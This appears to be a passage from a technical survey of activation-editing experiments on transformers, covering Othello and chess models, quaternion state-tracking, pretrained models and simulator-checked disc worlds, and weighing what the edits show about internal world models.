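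In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited one layer at a time to see at which layers the encoded board affected the network's output. They took a position with two possible next moves, played one, and edited the activations to encode the board the other would have produced. They then compared the network's scores for every square with its scores after actually reading the other move.

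The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect, although the probe there was 99.5% accurate. Hazineh and colleagues think that the network finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and uses it there to choose moves. If so, the board state can still be decoded from the last layers but no longer affects which move the network chooses.

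A similar gap appeared in networks with only one layer. The smallest of these played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board, but editing that board did not steer the next move. This is partly because the board becomes readable only after the network's single layer, so no later layer can turn it into moves. A network with four layers responded to edits much as the full-sized one did.

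### Deleting a chess piece

All the successful Othello edits so far were on networks trained on random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried the same techniques on a network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the cause was its small training set of about 130,000 games, and turned to chess, where millions of human games are available.

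Karvonen trained 8-layer and 16-layer networks on 16 million games in ordinary chess notation, read one character at a time. At least 99.6% of their moves were legal. Linear probes on the better layers identified the contents of more than 99% of squares.

The edit removed a piece that the network was about to move. If it was going to play a pawn from c2 to c3, for example, Karvonen subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations and left the written game unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the edited network and checked them against two boards, the real one and one without the pawn. Over 5,000 positions, the percentages of legal moves were:

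| Network | Legal on the original board | Legal on the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

Much of the rise from about 41% to over 90% could come from an output bias. The unedited networks did badly on the modified board mainly because they kept moving the missing piece. If an edit only discouraged moving that piece, most of the network's moves would be legal on both boards.

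Moves that are legal only once the piece has gone are better evidence. For instance, a queen on d3 can move to c2 only if the pawn there is gone. After the edit, 14.6% of the 16-layer network's moves were illegal on the original board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the modified board. So at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only on the modified board, and for the 8-layer network the figure is at least 8.6%. Before the edit, such moves could have made up no more than 0.2% of either network's play. A bias against moving the pawn would not explain why other pieces began to use its square, so the edit seems to have emptied the square as well.

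Removing the pawn on c2 also made the probe's readout of the other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths on each position and kept one that worked, the share of legal moves rose to about 98%. That figure is an upper limit on the method's performance rather than a fair measure of it, because Karvonen selected each strength by its result.

Editing a single layer showed the same pattern as in Othello. In the 8-layer network, the legal-move rate on the modified board was 7.7% after an edit at the first layer, peaked at 85.5% for edits in the middle, and was 42.5% after an edit at the last layer. The rate with no edit was almost the same as with the last-layer edit.

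### Relabelling the output

An edit at the last layer can still change the next move, but only by changing the answer directly. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) gives a clear example with a network trained on two versions of Othello. Both versions had the same rules, but one, called Iago, had scrambled square names.

The network represented the two versions in nearly the same way, apart from a rotation of its activations. The researchers estimated one rotation for all layers. They then gave the network an ordinary game, applied the rotation at a single layer and checked whether the network predicted the right next moves under the scrambled names. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing. Without the rotation the network scored −2.9, because it confidently predicted moves under the ordinary names.

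At any of the first seven layers, the rotation brought the score close to 1, early and late in the game. The later layers received activations in the form they would have had for Iago and computed the next move as usual. At the eighth and last layer, the rotation worked well for the first prediction, then got steadily worse as the game went on.

After the eighth layer, the only remaining step turns activations into scores for each square, so a rotation there can only relabel the output, replacing scores under the ordinary names with scores under the scrambled ones. At the start of the game, the task requires almost nothing else. Later, the activations contain much more information about the position, all computed under the ordinary names, and Chawla and colleagues argue that one rotation at the end cannot convert it all. They also note that a rotation estimated across all the layers may fit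 the last one less well, which could explain some of the decline.

Testing only opening moves would show little difference between an edit that relabels the model's output and one that changes its computation. The difference appeared in longer games, although each test still checked only the model's prediction of the next move.

They also trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Steering the network towards the variant at the fifth layer made its next moves fit the variant's board better, but the accuracy of a probe for that board hardly improved, even on the squares where the two boards differed. So a change in the moves the network predicts does not by itself show that the edit rewrote the board.

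### What a legal next move leaves open

Chawla and colleagues define a game by a starting board, a validation rule $V$, which gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule $u$. With $s^*$ for the edited board and $x$ for the next move, as before, a one-step legality test checks whether the network's moves match

$$V(s^*)$$

To show that the edit changed the state from which the network goes on computing, they would also have to match

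$$V(u(s^*, x))$$

after a further move.

The Othello results are strong evidence for the first of these formulas. Changing one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal in several directions at once, and the edited network got nearly the whole list of legal moves right, even on boards that no game could produce. An edit that only pushed the network towards or away from one particular square could not do that. The chess and beaker results also support the first formula, but less strongly, because a model can get much of the score just by avoiding a piece or a beaker.

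None of these experiments continues play after the edit, when the network would have to apply the update rule to the edited board. Suppose C4 holds a black disc, D4 and E4 hold white ones, and F4 is empty, so Black can play F4 and capture both white discs. An edit turns E4 black, which makes F4 illegal (assuming no other line allows it), and the network correctly stops predicting F4. Black then plays elsewhere, and White recaptures E4 from another direction with a move that is also legal in the original game. E4 is now white again in the edited world, so Black can play F4, but a network with only a bias against F4 would still not predict it. If White instead plays somewhere unrelated, F4 should remain illegal, and a network that has reverted to the original board will wrongly predict it.

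There are good reasons to expect the original board to return. As in the story about the drawers, every position except the edited one still encodes the original version. Nanda and colleagues also point out that a transformer cannot build the board by updating it one move per layer, because a full game would need about 60 layers and Othello-GPT has eight. If the network instead recomputes the board from the list of moves, the edited disc may disappear.

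Some evidence also suggests that Othello networks predict later moves using boards they computed earlier. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training discouraged it from computing anything at one move for use at later ones. The board was much harder to decode from the myopic network, which suggests that an ordinary network computes part of the board for later use. But the myopic network also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, which could explain some of the difference.

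Reapplying the edit at every move would not settle the matter, because success would show only that the network can use a board that someone else keeps correcting. The experimenter would also have to alternate the direction with the player, since "mine" in the linear code means black on one turn and white on the next. Adding the same direction each time would change the disc's colour every turn.

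A longer test would also need an unedited run for comparison. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, including those it ranks low. That total grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, so some illegal moves late in an edited game would occur even without the edit.

Cao and colleagues also argue that decoding a board from a network reveals little about how the network handles changes to the board. They cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. After two openings that led to the same board, this network accepted a next move in one case and rejected it in the other. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this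 problem. Yet the championship network's top prediction was legal about 95% of the time, so its next-move record gave little warning of how often its games would become invalid.

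## Tests where the update rule is known

To find out whether a network computes from an edited state, an experimenter has to look at what the network does after the edit. Shih and colleagues trained language models to solve, step by step, a puzzle with eight states and an exact rule for moving between them. They edited one intermediate state without changing the text, then checked whether the next state followed from the edited one.

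### A walk on eight states

Each puzzle gives a starting state and a list of moves, and the model has to work out where the walk ends. The states and moves are elements of a group, which is a set with a multiplication rule under which every step can be undone. If $s_{t-1}$ is the current state and $m_t$ the next move, the new state is

$$s_t = m_t\, s_{t-1}$$

One of the two groups is $Q_8$, which consists of the quaternions $1, i, j, k$ and their negatives. They multiply as follows:

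$$i^2 = j^2 = k^2 = -1, \qquad ij = k, \qquad ji = -k$$

The possible moves are $i$, $j$, $-i$ and $-j$. Each new move multiplies the current position on the left, so a walk that starts at 1 and makes the moves $i$ and then $j$ ends at $ji = -k$, while $j$ and then $i$ ends at $ij = k$.

A state therefore has a letter (counting 1 as a letter) and a sign. A model can find the letter by tallying the moves, because their order doesn't affect it. The sign does depend on the order, and a model can find it only by following the walk, which is why Shih and colleagues call it the hidden bit even though the model prints it. The second group, $D_8$, consists of the eight symmetries of a square. Order matters there too, and a half-turn corresponds to $-1$.

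For each group, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the state after every move and then give its final answer. Each state took two tokens, one for the letter and one for the sign.

### Changing a sign without changing the text

Suppose the trace has reached $i$. The experimenters edit the activations at the sign token, as they enter layer 12 of 28, so that they resemble those for $-i$. The printed token stays the same. To build the edit, the researchers averaged the activations for each state and found a 16-dimensional subspace $U$ that captured the difference between the two signs. They then added the part of the average difference that lies in that subspace:

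$$\tilde z = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the original activation, $\mu(s)$ is the average for state $s$, $\tilde s$ is the same state with the opposite sign, and $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part in $U$. The edit has rank 16, in a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions. Shih and colleagues call the subspace $U$ a register, like the small stores that hold a processor's working values. In later tests, one dimension was enough for the full effect in $Q_8$, and two were enough in $D_8$.

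If the next move is $j$, the original walk goes to $ji = -k$, and the edited walk should go to $j(-i) = k$. The table gives the correct next state for all four moves.

| Next move | From $i$ (original) | From $-i$ (edited) |
|---|---|---|
| $j$ | $-k$ | $k$ |
| $-j$ | $k$ | $-k$ |
| $i$ | $-1$ | $1$ |
| $-i$ | $1$ | $-1$ |

The experimenters gave the model a correct trace up to the edit and recorded its next sign, $\hat h$. Writing $h(s)$ for the sign of state $s$, they measured how often the model agreed with the edited world, and how much more often it did so than it agreed with the original one:

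$$R = P\big(\hat h = h(m\tilde s)\big), \qquad \text{CUS} = P\big(\hat h = h(m\tilde s)\big) - P\big(\hat h = h(ms)\big)$$

CUS stands for counterfactual update selectivity. After the rank-16 edit, agreement $R$ was 0.80 in $Q_8$ and 0.91 in $D_8$, compared with about 0.02 after rank-16 edits in random directions. Replacing the entire activation at the sign token worked no better than the rank-16 edit.

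The edit might simply have made a plus sign likelier. That would give the right answer after the move $j$, but the wrong one after $-j$, when the edited walk should go to $-k$. In the move-swap control, the experimenters kept the edited state and compared the result of the actual move $m$ with that of another move $m'$, using only cases where the two lead to different signs:

$$T = P\big(\hat h = h(m\tilde s)\big) - P\big(\hat h = h(m'\tilde s)\big)$$

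This score was 0.57 in $Q_8$ and 0.68 in $D_8$, so the effect of the edit depended on the move.

Another worry is that the prompt lists all the moves before the trace begins, so the model may already be working out the next state while it prints the current one. Activations taken from runs in state $-i$ could then also carry the next sign. To test this, Shih and colleagues took the activation from a single run in the counterfactual state, choosing a run whose next sign was the opposite of the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in $Q_8$ and 90% in $D_8$. In the remaining cases it produced the next sign from the run that supplied the activation.

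The results were stronger in a second model, Mistral-7B. Agreement reached 0.93 in $Q_8$ and 0.94 in $D_8$, and both controls scored between 0.84 and 0.89.

### Models that had not learned to write their states

The same edit did not work on the original Qwen model or on a version fine-tuned on the same puzzles with only the final answers. Their agreement with the edited world stayed at chance, around 50%. The corresponding Mistral models scored between 44% and 54%.

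A model that knew the rule and ignored the edit would almost never agree with the edited world, as happened with the random edits. The two models not trained on traces scored 50%, which suggests that they were guessing the next sign with or without the edit. Probes support this for $Q_8$, where they read the next sign with 96.5% accuracy from the model trained on traces but only 53.5% and 51.5% from the other two. In $D_8$, probes reached about 75% on the other two, so those models had part of the information. The comparison shows that training on traces taught the model to compute each state from the last, but not that the other models held a state that the edit failed to change.

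A model can also solve puzzles like these without computing each state from the one before. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a series of rearrangements of objects. The models read only the moves and never their own earlier answers. None of them seemed to work through the moves one at a time. They combined neighbouring moves into pairs, then combined the pairs, so that four moves became

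$$(m_4 m_3)(m_2 m_1)$$

This calculation does not use the state after the third move. An experimenter could therefore edit that state perfectly without changing the fourth state, even in a model that always gives the right answer.

### Changing the state or reversing the answer

In the table of moves, the edited column is the original column with every sign reversed. This must be so, because $-1$ commutes with every element of the group:

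$$m(-s) = -(ms)$$

An edit that only flipped the sign the model was about to print would therefore get every row right. The same is true of the half-turn in $D_8$, because it commutes with every element.

A simple reversal of the sign would pass both controls. There are only two signs, so whenever the model fails to print the one required by the edited world, it prints the one required by the original. Each selectivity score is therefore $2R - 1$ for the cases it covers, where $R$ is the agreement. In $Q_8$, for example, an agreement of 0.7975 gives a selectivity of 0.595. The controls show only that the edit did not favour one fixed sign or import the next sign from another run.

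The two explanations are closer than they may seem. The correct rule for the sign is

$$h(ms) = h(s) \oplus c(m, s)$$

where the bit $c$ depends on the move and the current letter, and $\oplus$ means that the sign reverses if $c$ is 1. A model that follows the rule takes in the current sign and reverses it when necessary. Changing the sign that goes into this calculation has the same effect as reversing the sign that comes out. The evidence for a state change therefore depends on whether the edit acts through the input that the model normally uses.

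Shih and colleagues looked for that input by cutting attention links one at a time. In $Q_8$, cutting the layer 22 link from the edited sign token to the position that predicts the next sign lowered selectivity from 0.595 to 0.035. Restoring the link brought selectivity back to 0.595, and cutting the corresponding link from the letter token left it at about 0.59. In $D_8$, no single link accounted for more than 24% of selectivity, but a set of four accounted for 69%. So the edit reaches the next state through attention to the token that holds the current sign, where a state change should act. A steering vector the paper also tested changed the next state nearly as often, but it lay mostly outside the register.

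But the model does not seem to depend on the layer-22 link when it runs without an edit. It still got 82% of signs right in $Q_8$ when the link was cut. If the link were its only source for the current sign, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. The model may recover the sign from the earlier text or through other layers. Cutting the link in an edited run did not restore the original signs. The selectivity of 0.035 means that the model's answers were split almost evenly between the two worlds, so some of the edit's effect probably passed through other links.

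A better test would change the letter as well. Suppose the edit turns $i$ into $j$. If the next move is $i$, the result changes from $-1$ to $k$, and the sign reverses. If the next move is $j$, the result changes from $-k$ to $-1$, and the sign stays the same. Reversing every sign would fail here, although a more elaborate relabelling of the outputs (multiplying each of them on the right by $-k$) would still work. In a group some relabelling always will, since

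$$m\tilde s = (ms)(s^{-1}\tilde s)$$

A move that cannot be undone would rule out relabelling altogether. If a reset sent every state to 1, the edited and original walks would both reach 1, and a model that was only relabelling its output would give the wrong state.

*Latent Assembly* (Chen, Zhang and Feng, 2026) goes beyond sign reversals, using transformers that were compiled from a known program instead of trained. It covers all 64 ordered pairs of the eight symmetries of a square. A single written state leads to eight different results, depending on the operation that follows.

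The researchers also built two transformers with identical behaviour. One computed its next step from the state that they edited, and the other used a duplicate of that state. The edit produced the right result in all 64 cases in the first transformer and in none in the second. This shows that a network can contain a perfectly readable copy of a state that it never uses. Because the researchers put the unused copy there deliberately, the experiment validates the method but doesn't show how often trained models have one.

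### What carries the edit forward

Shih and colleagues also let the Qwen models write their own traces. They kept only runs that were correct up to the edit (46% in $Q_8$ and 77% in $D_8$), edited the latest sign token, and let the model continue. Agreement on the next state was 0.90 in $D_8$, above the 0.70 threshold they had set before scoring the runs, but 0.66 in $Q_8$. The table shows how often the states that followed agreed with the edited world (the middle three rows are calculated from their selectivity scores).

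| Sign checked | $Q_8$ | $D_8$ |
|---|---|---|
| First state after the edit | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Second state | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Third state | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Fourth state | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Final answer | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The rise after the first state in $Q_8$ is probably noise, because the margins of error overlap and the later rows cover only the longer walks.

The edit's effect hardly fades, but only the first row is a clear test of the activations. Once the model has printed a state from the edited walk, it can calculate the rest from the text, as models readily do. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small Qwen model to write out long multiplication, then changed numbers in its working. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in $8493 \times 7$, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451. Later steps generally followed the altered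 number, though the model sometimes took a shortcut and ignored the change, especially when multiplying by 0 or 1.

Such errors can last a long time. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) added 10 to a counter that a model had written in its own history. The error persisted unless the model received a reminder of the correct value, which corrected all 20 runs within two steps.

An experimenter could separate the two routes in the quaternion puzzle by restoring the original sign in the text after the first edited step. If the model then returned to the original walk, the edit must have been affecting later steps through the text.

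Another option is to use a model that prints no intermediate results. In *SCIT*, Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) studied models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words. In one example, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13. The researchers copied in activations from a problem in which 11 red balls were left, so the model should add those 11 to the original 8 blue balls and answer 19. In small models based on GPT-2, copying the value vectors from the reasoning steps produced the expected answer in at least 99.6% of cases. Activations from problems that shared only the final answer, or only some of the quantities, worked much less well, so the edit did more than copy over an answer.

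In several models with 8 billion parameters, the same edit to the reasoning steps had no effect, but copying the activations stored for the prompt worked at least 97% of the time. These models seem to have retrieved the numbers they needed from the question, much as other models retrieve information from the first mention of an object in a story.

### New operations in pretrained models

Models not trained on a special puzzle have no predefined state to edit, so experimenters first have to find a suitable one. Ma and colleagues transplanted their shared code for a model's activations from one passage to another before revealing the operation to perform. The result matched the transplanted state 91% of the time, and 88% of the facts that should have stayed the same did. With a separate code for each operation, the figures were 72% and 75%. Blocking the routes associated with the shared code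 removed about 75% of the effect, while blocking similar routes elsewhere removed 15%.

They also averaged these two measures with a third, which tracked whether the edit avoided copying irrelevant details from the other passage. The average was 0.88 for transplants from similar passages and 0.53 for random ones. This average is hard to interpret because an edit that did nothing would score 0.67.

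Chen and colleagues ran a more concrete test on tables of people. In one run, the model selected Alice's record to look up her job. The researchers copied the activations from just after the selection into a run with a different table, where the model was about to give Bob's city. The model then named Alice's city as listed in the new table. The copied activations therefore encoded which record to read, because if they had held Alice's job, the model should have named the job. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B named Alice's city every time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 83% of the time.

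They then linked three operations, in which the model looked up a sensor reading, added a correction and compared the result with a threshold. Redirecting the first step to another sensor produced the answer implied by the new reading in 99% of cases in Qwen and 92% in Gemma. Many readings lead to the same answer, so no fixed relabelling of the answers would explain this. In one set of 143 cases, the new answer also differed from the one the model would reach by skipping the correction, and the chain gave the correct answer in all of them. But an external program ran each operation separately and passed the activations between them, so the experiment does not show that a model would carry the edited value through all three steps by itself.

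In a counting test, the model does all the updating. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave models long rows of identical items. They replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a row of a different length, then added more items. If the edit changed the running count, the model should count the new items from the other row's total. gpt-oss-20b did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma-4-26B in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Control edits from rows of the same length changed nothing. But counting has the same weakness as the quaternion signs, because adding seven to the count before three new items arrive gives the same total as adding seven to the final answer.

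An edit can also change later tokens without changing the next one, so a test that checks only the next token would miss its effect. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) split the activations of a model writing out a number into a part tied to the digit it was about to write and a part that was not. For example, if the model is about to write the 4 in 47, taking the second part from a run on 42 would leave the 4 in place and change the digit after it. In the experiments, the current digit was about equally likely whether both parts came from the same run (a probability of 0.963) or from different runs (0.965), but swapping the second part changed the digits that followed.

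Dai and Fan also tried their edit on stories in which objects swap places twice, so the order of events matters. In Gemma-4-26B, they replaced the activations for the second swap with those from a story in which the first swap had been different. Depending on the condition, 28% to 59% of the model's answers about locations then matched the other story, compared with 13% to 39% after a control edit. But when asked about the first swap, the model always gave the one in the text. When it was allowed to reason in writing before answering, it reread the story and returned to the original story's locations in 38 of 39 cases.

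## Edits checked against a simulator: altered games, moving discs and video

An experimenter can work out by hand what should follow from an edit when there are eight states and a multiplication rule. This is impractical for moving objects, since a single frame of video contains thousands of numbers. But if a simulator produced the model's training data, it can also produce what should follow from an edit. The experimenter changes one fact in the simulator, makes the same change in the model's activations, and compares the model's output with the simulator's.

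Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, used this design to find out which environments lead to a model whose state an experimenter can set. They trained a separate eight-layer transformer on each of four versions of Othello and several versions of a world of moving discs. The architecture and training stayed the same, so differences in the results should come from the environments, although some environments may be harder to learn.

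### Three ways to write a state

As before, $u$ is the update rule and $r$ the read-out, which here produces a frame. If an edit replaces $s$ with $s^*$, the model should stop predicting $o = r(u(s))$ and predict

$$o^* = r(u(s^*))$$

In Othello, the target is the set of legal moves on the edited board. Brodjian and colleagues tried three editors, each of which changes the activations $z$ only at the latest position.

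Pseudoinverse injection starts from a linear probe, $f(z) = Wz + b$, that reads the state from the activations. It finds the smallest change that moves the probe's reading to $s^*$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

$$z^* = z + \alpha W^{+}\big(s^* - f(z)\big)$$

Gradient steering works like the original Othello-GPT edits. It uses a probe with a hidden layer and takes 100 small steps at every layer, starting from a chosen one.

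The inverse map reverses the direction of the probe. It is a small network $g$ that predicts activations from simulator states. Brodjian and colleagues trained it on about 1.2 million ordinary pairs of the two, with no examples of edits. To edit the model, they overwrite the activations at one layer with the network's prediction for the new state:

$$z^* = g(s^*)$$

If the inverse map works where the other two editors fail, activations that produce the right output exist, but the directions found with the probes do not lead to them.

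### Edit Index and Edit Fidelity

An edit can make the intended change and ruin the rest of the picture, so Brodjian and colleagues use two scores. Write $\hat o$ for the model's prediction before the edit and $\hat o^*$ for its prediction afterwards. The Edit Index looks only at the rays or squares where $o$ and $o^*$ differ. On those, let $d_{\text{new}}$ be the root-mean-square error (RMSE) between $\hat o^*$ and the edited world's output $o^*$, and let $d_{\text{old}}$ be the error between $\hat o^*$ and the original world's output $o$. Then

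$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}$$

The index runs from −1, a perfect match with the original world, to +1, a perfect match with the edited one. Edit Fidelity covers the whole output and compares the error after the edit with the error from making no edit:

$$\text{Edit Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}(\hat o^*, o^*)}{\text{RMSE}(\hat o, o^*)}$$

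Here 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than leaving the model alone, and a negative score is worse.

Suppose a picture is four pixels wide and contains a disc of brightness 0.8. In the original world the next frame is (0, 0.8, 0, 0), which the unedited model predicts exactly. In the edited world the next frame is (0, 0, 0.8, 0), and the edited model predicts (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0). On the two middle pixels, this prediction is 0.2 away from the edited frame and 0.6 away from the original, so the Edit Index is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. Over all four pixels, the edit reduces the error against the edited frame from 0.57 to 0.14, which gives an Edit Fidelity of 0.75.

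If the edit also lit both outer pixels at 0.6, the Edit Index would still be 0.5, but Edit Fidelity would drop to 0.21. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if the index is at least 0.4 and fidelity at least 0.25, so this edit would fail.

### Othello with simpler rules

One variant of Othello lets players place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, including diagonally. Trapped discs still flip, but an average move flips 0.27 discs, compared with 2.2 in the standard game. A second variant uses the same placement rule without flipping. The third keeps the standard placement rule but removes flipping, so every game fills in the same chequerboard pattern and a disc's square determines its colour.

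In the disc world, two discs move across a flat area in straight lines at constant speed. An observer sends out a fan of 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits none. The model's only input is this strip of 128 values. It has to infer a disc's distance from how many rays the disc covers and from whether one disc hides the other. An edit moves one disc to a random free position and leaves both velocities unchanged.

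In the table, a probe skill of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing without the model's activations, and 1 means it reads the state perfectly. The editor columns give Edit Index, then Edit Fidelity, over 1,000 edits. Without an edit, the Edit Index was always −0.89 or lower.

| Environment | Linear probe skill | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
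| Standard Othello | 0.98 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.62 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.95 | 0.35 / 0.17 | −0.06 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.49 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.99 | −0.23 / 0.19 | −0.96 / −0.01 | −0.03 / 0.26 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | −0.95 / 0.00 | −0.97 / −0.01 | −0.93 / −0.01 |
| Discs, 128 rays | 0.87 | −0.10 / 0.04 | −0.16 / 0.04 | 0.59 / 0.66 |
| Discs, 8 rays | 0.89 | 0.21 / 0.00 | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.71 / 0.73 |

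Brodjian and colleagues chose each editor's layer and strength based on its results on these same edits, but choosing them on separate edits changed no score by more than 0.1.

Every editing method works on standard Othello, and each simplification of the rules makes the board harder to edit. Probe skill does not predict this difficulty. It is perfect in the variant where every edit fails, because the colours there can be read directly from the list of moves, and even a probe on a network with random weights scores 1.00.

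That variant is an extreme case because a disc on a given square always has the same colour. The training games therefore never show how a disc of the other colour there would affect the legal moves. The simulator can still calculate the legal moves after a flip, but training did not require the model to learn them.

The game with adjacent placement and no flips is less clear-cut, because a disc's colour still affects which moves are legal. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map only to boards after move 20, the Edit Index rose from −0.03 to 0.86. The same map worked at nearby even-numbered moves but failed at odd-numbered ones, when the other player is about to move. This model does use colour to choose its moves, but it apparently represents colour differently from turn to turn. An edit can therefore fail because the experimenter encoded the right fact in a form the model doesn't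 use at that move.

### Discs that a probe can find but not move

In the disc world, pseudoinverse injection can make the linear probe output exactly the position the experimenter chose, while the predicted frame hardly changes. The direction used to decode a disc's position therefore does not control where the model draws the disc. One reason may be that position is easy to decode from almost any processing of the frames. A probe with a hidden layer scored 0.97 on the trained model and 0.95 on a network with random weights.

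Brodjian and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for why steering failed. It still failed when they shaded the discs so that any small movement changed the picture, and when five observers around the arena watched the discs at once. It also failed in a model that treated each whole frame as a token, as the Othello model treats each move.

Steering improved when the probe classified positions into bins instead of predicting coordinates. With 8 rays, evenly spaced bins raised the gradient steering score from −0.07 to between 0.35 and 0.39. Bins that grouped positions with the same appearance raised it to 0.59. The model seems to represent what the observer will see more directly than where the discs are.

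The layers at which the inverse map works support the same conclusion. In standard Othello, it succeeds only after layers 4 and 5, which fits Hazineh and colleagues' finding that edits work best in the middle layers. By then the model seems to have the information it needs from earlier moves. When Brodjian and colleagues stopped the last two layers from attending to earlier moves, the model's prediction error rose by only 0.013 nats, compared with at least 0.258 nats when they stopped the last four.

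In the disc world, the inverse map's Edit Index climbs gradually to 0.59 after layer 6 and is still 0.55 after layer 8, the last layer. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the model shifts the recent frames forward in its early layers, then refines a picture of the next frame, and that the inverse map writes a rough version of this picture. Only the output layer follows layer 8, so the inverse map must have produced nearly all of the picture itself. A separate network of the same size, trained to generate the next frame directly from the simulator's state, scored 0.61 without using the transformer.

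A good score in the disc world is therefore weak evidence of a state change. It also barely tests the update rule, because a disc moves at most 0.12 units per frame and has a radius of 0.5. An edit that draws the disc in its new place will be nearly right even if the model never applies the disc's velocity.

### What prediction forces a model to remember

To explain why some boards are editable and others are not, Brodjian and colleagues turn to computational mechanics, a theory of how much of the past a predictor needs. Let $x_{\le t}$ be everything observed so far, $o_{>t}$ the future observations, and $i_{>t}$ any future inputs that someone else chooses, such as where a camera will point. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same predictions whatever those inputs turn out to be:

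$$x_{\le t} \sim x'_{\le t} \iff P(o_{>t} \mid x_{\le t}, i_{>t}) = P(o_{>t} \mid x'_{\le t}, i_{>t}) \ \text{ for all } i_{>t}$$

The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Suppose nobody in the story about the key ever opens a drawer or mentions the key again. The version with the key in drawer A and the version with it in drawer B then share a causal state, so a model could predict both perfectly without recording which drawer the key was in.

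A causal state can leave out facts that the simulator keeps, such as colour in the chequerboard game. In standard Othello, flips make the board a complicated function of the moves, and there may be no simpler summary that predicts as well. Brodjian and colleagues propose that this makes the model more likely to represent the board and use that representation.

The theory also suggests how to make a state more editable. If a model has to prepare for more possible futures, it can discard fewer distinctions between histories. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by drawing each frame of the disc world from a different viewpoint. The model read a frame, and its activations were fixed before it received the next viewpoint. It then predicted the new frame from that viewpoint, with attention only to the position that held those activations.

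With 8 rays, this training raised pseudoinverse injection from 0.21 to 0.55 and gradient steering from −0.07 to 0.42, both with enough fidelity to count as successes. With 128 rays, the scores rose only to 0.20 and 0.14. When the model could attend to the whole history after learning the viewpoint, both methods did worse than in the ordinary disc world (−0.79 and −0.61 with 8 rays), presumably because the model could look back at earlier frames, so no single position had to hold all the information. The comparison doesn't include a model with the same restricted attention but a fixed viewpoint, so part of the improvement may come from the restriction alone.

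Causal states describe how much a model must remember but not how it stores the information. The views from five fixed observers determine the discs' positions very well, and different positions soon produce different frames, so the causal state should be close to the simulator's own state. Steering still failed. Brodjian and colleagues reply that the five viewpoints never change, so the model never has to prepare for an unknown one. That seems right, but it means editability depends on both whether the model needs the positions and when it has to work them out.

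Training data can also make two facts hard to edit separately. *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model* describes orikabeli's informal attempt to edit a small model of a robot arm pushing a block. A probe could read both positions, but orikabeli could steer only the arm's. orikabeli suggests this is because the block moves only when the arm does in the training data. Brodjian and colleagues trained one model on discs that always moved as a rigid pair, and the inverse map could still move one disc alone, with an Edit Index of 0.41. So an edit can sometimes separate objects that always moved together in training, though probe steering failed here too.

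### The frame after next

The scores so far cover only the first frame after an edit. Brodjian and colleagues also let the disc model continue by itself in 32 cases. A single write with the inverse map scored 0.61 on the first frame and −0.63 on the next, when the disc was largely back on its old path.

The model had processed its input again. One frame showed the disc in its new place, but all the earlier frames showed it somewhere else, and the prediction followed the earlier frames. The same reversion seemed likely for Othello-GPT and for the story about the drawers.

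To make the edit last, Brodjian and colleagues rewrote the history:

1. Run the simulator backwards from the edited state to find where the moved disc would have been in every earlier frame.
2. Keep the first frame. At each step after that, use the inverse map to write the matching earlier state into the model, and let the model's prediction replace the next frame of the history.
3. When the whole history has been replaced, write the edited state once more and let the model continue.

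In the examples, the disc then stayed on its new path for 15 frames. But by then the experimenters had changed the visible frames as well as the activations, and an unedited model given a consistent set of frames would also continue them. The method is useful for controlling a model, but it does not show that an edited state can persist while the model still sees the original frames. It also works only where the simulator can run backwards, and the rewritten frames drift away from the simulator's.

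### A model that cannot look back

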